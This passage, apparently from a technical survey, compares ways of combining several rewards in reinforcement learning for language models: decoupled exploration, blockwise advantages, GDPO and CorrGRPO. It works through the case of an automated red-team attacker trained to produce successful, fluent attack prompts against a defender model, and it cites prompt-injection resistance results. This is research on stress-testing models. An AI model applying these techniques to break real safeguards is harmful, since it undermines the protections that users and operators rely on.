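Novelty bonuses can also have their own model. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) trained one policy on the task reward plus an exploration bonus, and a second policy on the first one's experience using only the task reward. The bonus therefore affects which attempts the second policy learns from, but doesn't add to the reward it counts for them.

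They tested this in two simple environments with rare rewards. In a grid, the agent has to make the right move at every step to reach a goal. In a hallway, it has to stop at the goal and stay there, though the bonus may lead it to explore further. In the smallest grid, two of the three decoupled algorithms came close to the best possible score with almost every bonus weight between 0.01 and 100. Ordinary agents were more sensitive to the weight, especially when it was large. In the hallway, no algorithm learned much with very large or very small weights. The decoupled agents reached high scores in up to 40% fewer episodes on some tasks, but one of the three did badly in all the hallway tasks.

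Schäfer and colleagues attribute much of the instability to the second policy learning from attempts it would not have made itself. Two of the algorithms correct for this by giving more weight to actions that the second policy is more likely to take than the first is, and these weights can become extreme. A penalty on the difference between the two policies made training steadier.

The problem could be worse for language models, because the full correction for a prompt multiplies together one ratio per token. If the second attacker is 10% more likely than the explorer to choose each of 50 tokens, the prompt gets a weight of 1.1^50, or about 117. The second attacker would also get no reward for variety, so it would probably settle on one trick. A red team could instead keep the explorer's successful prompts, or get variety from a separate model that writes the goals, as Beutel and colleagues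 do.

### Rewards for part of a response

When a whole response shares one advantage, a penalty for a missing format tag also makes the correct mathematics in that response less likely. Debate avoids some of this by giving each player's turn its own reward. For instance, Kenton and colleagues penalised the critic for exceeding a word limit without changing the generator's score. Rewards can be separated in the same way within a single response.

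Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, trained models to solve a mathematics problem and then state their confidence in the answer. The reward for correctness applies only to the solution, and the reward for accurate confidence applies only to the confidence report. If g_t is the change that makes token t more likely, the update is roughly

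update = A_solution × (average g_t over the solution) + A_confidence × (average g_t over the report)

Averaging within each part prevents a long solution from swamping a short report.

The usual alternative is to add the two rewards. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence. An earlier method called RLCR uses the reward c − (q − c)². If a model has probability p of being right and honestly reports q = p, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This is never negative, so trying is at least as good as refusing with zero confidence, which earns 0.

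Pavlenko and colleagues then replaced the squared penalty with a logarithmic one, which also rewards honest confidence. When they added it to the correctness reward, the model often learned to refuse to answer and report extremely low confidence. The arithmetic suggests why. An honest attempt now earns

p + p·log p + (1 − p)·log(1 − p)

on average, which is negative whenever p is below about 0.65. At p = 0.5 it is −0.19, while a refusal still earns about 0. The model therefore does better by refusing every problem that it expects to solve less than 65% of the time.

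Applying each reward to its own part of the output removes this incentive, because the solution is not rewarded for being easy to judge. With separate rewards and the same logarithmic penalty, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 76.7% of MATH-500 after 1,024 steps. With the squared penalty, separation barely changed accuracy, which was 75.1% with separate rewards and 75.0% with the RLCR reward. Separation therefore helps mainly when the rewards would otherwise be combined badly.

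A later part of a response also needs a fair comparison group. A stated confidence of 0.6 scores −0.16 after a correct solution and −0.36 after a wrong one, so comparing all the confidence reports in a group would credit some of them just for coming after a correct solution. Pavlenko and colleagues compare each report only with reports whose solutions had the same outcome. This requires several attempts with each outcome, and an attacker that rarely succeeds would produce too few successes.

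Their method also needs to know where each part begins and ends. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) find the relevant tokens automatically. The model processes its response twice, once with and once without the information that one reward depends on, such as the reference answer. The more its prediction for a token changes, the more relevant that token is to the reward. They spread half of the advantage evenly across the tokens and the other half in proportion to relevance. A token three times as relevant as the average gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 times the usual advantage, and an irrelevant one gets half.

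After ten steps of training on tool calls, this model produced the right format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% when every token received the same advantage. The final scores were close. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to write database queries reached 73.2% accuracy with the method and 71.6% without it. When Zhai and colleagues shuffled the relevance weights among the tokens of each response, accuracy was 71.0%, so the gain depends on weighting the right tokens.

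A length reward cannot be assigned to particular tokens. Rewarding an attack for fluency raises a similar difficulty, because the words that make the prompt fluent are also the words that have to beat the defender. Separating rewards by token works better for format rules and confidence reports. Even then, the same weights produce all the tokens, so training on one part of a response can change how the model writes another.

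### A separate scale for each reward

*GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA (January 2026), keeps one model and one advantage for the whole response but normalises each reward before adding them:

A_k = (r_k − group mean of r_k) / (group standard deviation of r_k)

A = w1·A_1 + w2·A_2 + ...

A final step normalises A over the whole batch so that adding rewards does not make the updates larger. The paper's own argument for GDPO is that GRPO loses information. If one of two attempts earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or two, while GDPO gives it twice as much advantage for earning both as for earning one.

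More important for crowding out, the weights come after the group normalisation, so they no longer cancel. Here are the four prompts from the earlier example, with GDPO's values before the batch step. The last method, CorrGRPO, is explained below.

| Case and method | Fluency 0.2 | Fluency 0.4 | Fluency 0.6 | Fluency 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fail, w = 0.01: GRPO | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
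| All fail, w = 0.01: GDPO | −0.013 | −0.004 | +0.004 | +0.013 |
| All fail, w = 0.01: CorrGRPO | −0.003 | −0.001 | +0.001 | +0.003 |
| First succeeds, w = 1: GRPO | +1.52 | −1.18 | −0.51 | +0.17 |
| First succeeds, w = 1: GDPO | +0.39 | −1.02 | −0.13 | +0.76 |
| First succeeds, w = 1: CorrGRPO | +0.67 | −0.52 | −0.22 | +0.07 |

With GDPO, a small fluency weight now keeps the fluency signal small when all four prompts fail. But when one prompt succeeds and the two rewards have equal weights, the most fluent failure gets a higher advantage than the successful attack. This happens because the fluency scores vary about half as much as the success scores, and normalising them separately stretches them to the same spread. The fluent failure gets the higher advantage once the fluency weight passes 0.86, compared with 1.67 under GRPO. A designer who switches to GDPO and keeps the old weights may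 therefore make a bonus stronger without noticing.

GDPO stretches smaller differences further. Fluency scores of 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56 would produce the same advantages as those in the table, although no reader would notice the difference in fluency.

The batch step can also bring back the original problem. If every attempt in the batch fails, all the advantages are w times the fluency advantages, and the final division cancels w. With 64 groups of eight attempts and an attack success rate of 0.1%, this happens in about 60% of batches. When the defender is strong, GDPO therefore gives little protection at the start of training, which is when it is most needed.

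### Results with GDPO

In *GDPO*'s tool-calling experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and used the correct format in 80.7% of cases, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% under GRPO. Summing the rewards without dividing by the spread gave 29.3% accuracy, and the model never learned the format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so correctness may have outweighed format. Removing the division kept Wang's agents from collapsing, but it can apparently leave a useful auxiliary reward too weak to learn from.

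In a second experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model earned one reward for correct mathematics and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The last two rows below use a gate, so that a response earned the length reward only if its answer was correct:

| Training | Accuracy on AIME | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
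| GRPO with gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO with gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With separate normalisation, models still learned the easy reward first. Under both methods, a smaller model nearly maximised the length reward within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell and later recovered. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the larger model exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. With the gate, correctness dropped only slightly at first, and changes to the weight had more predictable effects. There was no run without a length reward, so the experiment does not measure how much that reward reduced accuracy.

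*BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) also combined separate normalisation with a gate, for image captions. A caption received its reward for clear and fluent language only if its length was close enough to that of a reference caption. The 3-billion-parameter model improved by 5.0 points on a test of how useful its captions were and by 30.2 in comparisons of overall quality. An earlier model trained for usefulness had gained 12.6 on usefulness but lost 16.6 on overall quality. The new method changed the rewards as well as the normalisation, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the normalisation.

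GDPO's advantage in accuracy may also take time to appear. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, ran a similar mathematics experiment with three models. After 50 steps, GRPO was 0.8 to 1.4 points more accurate than GDPO on all three. The runs in *GDPO* lasted 500 steps.

### Rewards that rarely vary

Zheng and colleagues identify an imbalance that GDPO does not correct. After separate normalisation, each reward contributes the same total of squared advantages in every group where it varies, and nothing in the others. Its influence over a batch therefore depends on how many groups it varies in. For an attacker that succeeds 5% of the time, success varies in about 34% of groups of eight, while fluency varies in nearly all of them. With equal weights, fluency's total is then about three times that of success. If the success rate falls to 0.5%, fluency's total is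 about 25 times as large.

They correct this by multiplying the advantages of the rarer reward by the square root of the ratio, up to a maximum of 5. Here the multiplier on success would be about 1.7 against the first defender and 5 against the second. In training on tool calls, the format reward reached 0.8 by step 14 or 15 with the correction, compared with step 19 under GDPO. The correction also reduced interference between auxiliary rewards. Adding a length reward lowered correct formatting from 97.1% to 94.4% under GDPO, but only from 97.6% to 97.4% with the correction.

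The correction strengthens whichever reward varies least often, which may not be the main one. In the mathematics experiment, most responses soon met the length limit, so the length reward rarely varied and gained weight. On the 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced overlong responses from 6.8% to 1.1% but lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 56.0%. A second version, which strengthened only positive advantages, reached 58.3% accuracy on the same model. A designer worried about crowding out could apply the correction only to the main reward, though the correction does nothing when success never varies.

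### Dividing by correlations

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep GRPO's weighted sum and change only what they divide it by:

A_i = (R_i − group mean of R) / √(sum of all correlations between the rewards)

Each reward's correlation with itself counts as 1, so the sum for two rewards with correlation ρ is 2 + 2ρ, whatever their weights. A reward that does not vary drops out, so only fluency remains in an all-fail group. The method then divides by 1, and the fluency weight keeps its full effect.

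This method ranks the attempts within a group exactly as GRPO does, since both rescale the same total, but it changes how much each group counts. All-fail groups with a small bonus contribute almost nothing to the update, and a successful attack keeps its lead over a fluent failure in the mixed group. The method has no batch step that would undo these effects.

The formula is unstable when two rewards are perfectly opposed. Suppose one attack in a group of four succeeds and is the only one to miss a format bonus of 0.1. The correlation is −1, so the sum is 0, and only a small constant prevents division by zero. With the constant in the published code, the successful attack gets an advantage of about 675, compared with 1.73 under GRPO. Such a group would overwhelm the rest of the batch, so designers using the method in adversarial training should set a sensible minimum for the divisor.

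Hu and colleagues tested CorrGRPO on code generation with seven rewards. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it solved an average of 51.5% of problems across four benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO. They also trained agents to complete tasks while resisting prompt injection. With GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter agent resisted every attack but completed only 52.4% of ordinary tasks. With CorrGRPO, it completed 95.2%, and 1.5% of attacks succeeded. There were only 21 ordinary tasks, so the agent completed 11 with GRPO and 20 with CorrGRPO. An 8-billion-parameter agent showed no gain in combined utility and security on the same benchmark. The attacks were fixed, so the experiment does not test what happens when an attacker learns.

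### A working weight can still be too high

Separate normalisation would have helped the attacker choosing between policies A and B against the improved defender. Under GRPO, the average update favoured B even with a fluency weight w of 0.01. In the same groups of four A prompts and four B prompts, GDPO gives A an average advantage of about 0.066 for its greater success and subtracts w for its lower fluency, so the update favours A as long as w is below about 0.066.

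A weight of 0.01 now works as intended, but with a weight of 0.2 the attacker still learns the worse policy. If the defender improved again and both success rates fell to a tenth of their current values, the threshold would drop to about 0.007, so a weight of 0.01 would also be too high.
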